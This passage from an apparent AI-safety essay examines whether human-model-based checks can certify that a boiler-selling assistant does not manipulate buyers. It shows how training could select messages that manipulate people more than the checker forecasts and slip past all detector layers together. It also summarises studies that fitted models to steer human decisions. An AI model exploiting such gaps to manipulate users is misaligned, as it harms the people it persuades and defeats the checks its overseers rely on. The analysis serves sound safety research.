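Training can select for a human model's errors, which would often cancel out if they were unrelated to what an assistant writes. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for selling boilers and allows only messages that the human model forecasts will have an acceptable effect. Among the allowed messages, training will favor those that work better on real people than the model predicts.

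Suppose the forecasts were far better than current ones, and their errors had a standard deviation of only 5 points. Suppose also that every candidate message had a forecast exactly at the benchmark, and that training found the message with the largest real effect.

| Candidate messages | Average overshoot of the most effective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 1,000 | 16 points |

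A randomly chosen message has a 2% chance of overshooting a tolerance of 10 points, but the most effective of 100 messages has a 90% chance. The developer could therefore find that the model is highly accurate on ordinary messages and still deploy an assistant that breaks the rule in most conversations. Real training would be less efficient at finding the most effective messages. If the assistant's information about each message's real effect has a correlation of 0.4 with the forecast's error, the average overshoot with 100 candidates falls to 5 points.

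Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification's measure of harm can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the measure. The same warning applies to their example of allowing for errors in a world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe under the model is safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1% and 50 messages, that bound is 61%. But ε has to be the error rate for the messages the assistant actually sends. If the model is wrong about 1% of all messages and the assistant can choose among 100, there is a 63% chance that the model is wrong about at least one of them.

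Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed in "Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making" (2020) that a fitted model of people can be used to steer them. They used neural network models of human choice to train an adversary, which then tried to shift real participants toward a target pattern of behavior. It succeeded in all three tasks, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and making a social decision. CSIRO's *AI's influence on human decision making* presents the work for a general audience.

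Those were simple games, and the neural networks of 2020 were much weaker than today's. In later experiments, researchers fitted a model of how people combine an AI system's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to lead people toward particular decisions. This worked across various tasks, and people often noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) adds an attack that exploits timing in a sequence of human decisions, and argues that robustness tests must include such human factors. A checker that examined only the text of each message would miss an attack based on when the messages arrived.

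These results bear on Dalrymple and colleagues' reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is only partly convincing for manipulation, because a manipulator needs a model that is accurate only about a few messages that work, while a verifier needs one that is never badly wrong about any message the assistant might send. The 2020 adversary, for example, succeeded with a model that nobody would have accepted as the basis for a safety proof.

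Neither set of experiments tested a system that passes a check based on one human model while learning from how people really respond. Researchers could begin by simulating buyers who form beliefs through a short mental search that reacts to stories and anchors. They could base the checker on a model with a constant evidence weight, then train an assistant to sell boilers to these buyers under that check. Measuring the gap between the checker's forecast and the buyers' simulated beliefs during training would show how quickly the assistant learns to exploit the difference between the two models. If even a small difference between two known models led to a large gap, a guarantee based on a model of real people would deserve little trust.

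Two precautions are justified without any experiment. A developer should measure the human model's accuracy on messages from the finished assistant, and again after each round of training. Keeping users' reactions out of the reward also helps, because an assistant that never learns which messages affect users more than the human model predicts is less able to favor them.

### A specification in layers

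Because the three models fail in different ways, a developer might combine them. An ideal-observer layer would list every relevant finding the assistant has, including those it leaves out, and calculate what the evidence supports. An updating layer would calculate the range of beliefs a limited reader could reach, given how the assistant divides and presents the findings. A catalog layer would check for influences that the updating formula ignores, such as an alarmed tone. The developer would then ask a random sample of users what they believe, using the sampling model to determine how many answers are needed.

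Each layer would catch something that the others miss. If the assistant mentions the rust in plain words but omits the pressure test that the boiler passed, only the list of findings would catch the omission. If it reports everything but splits the evidence for failure into eight hints and puts the rest in one paragraph, only the updating layer would catch the problem. The catalog would catch a frightening story told alongside a complete and balanced report.

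A developer with such a system could promise that the assistant reports only listed findings, that what it omits wouldn't change the supported belief by more than a stated amount, and that average beliefs in the last audit were within a stated distance of the benchmark. This promise is weaker than "this assistant doesn't manipulate", but an outsider could check each part of it.

The drawback is that the layers also raise false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, and each layer independently catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones.

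| A message fails if | Manipulative messages caught (of 20) | Fair messages flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| any layer flags it | 20 | 140 |
| at least two layers flag it | 18 | 7 |
| all three layers flag it | 10 | 0 |

Requiring two flags makes sense only if the three layers are all trying to detect the same thing, even though it looks like much the best choice. Under that rule, the omitted pressure test, the eight hints and the frightening story would each get only one flag and pass. If the layers are meant to cover each other's gaps, one flag has to be enough, and then only about one in eight flagged messages is manipulative.

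The numbers for manipulative messages are also optimistic, because they depend on the layers failing independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two independent safeguards that each fail at most once in n cases fail together at most once in n² cases. The layers here would often share a cause of failure. The same language model might compile the findings and search for tactics, and training that rewards persuasion would favor messages that get past all three layers at once. If all three miss the same messages, together they catch 16 of the 20, as many as one layer alone.

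False alarms accumulate over a conversation. If a single flag is enough to raise an alarm, a fair assistant that sends 20 messages has a 95% chance of triggering at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, each layer would have to wrongly flag only about one message in 1,200. The detector in the DeepMind study is far from that rate, since it was about 95% accurate on clear examples and much worse on harder ones.

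With error rates like these, a flag could prompt the assistant to revise the message, by adding the pressure test or dropping the cellar, but it can't be grounds for blocking the assistant or fining its developer. A needless revision usually does the user little harm. But if the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, the buyer should get an urgent warning, and a catalog layer that can't distinguish real urgency from false urgency might tone it down.
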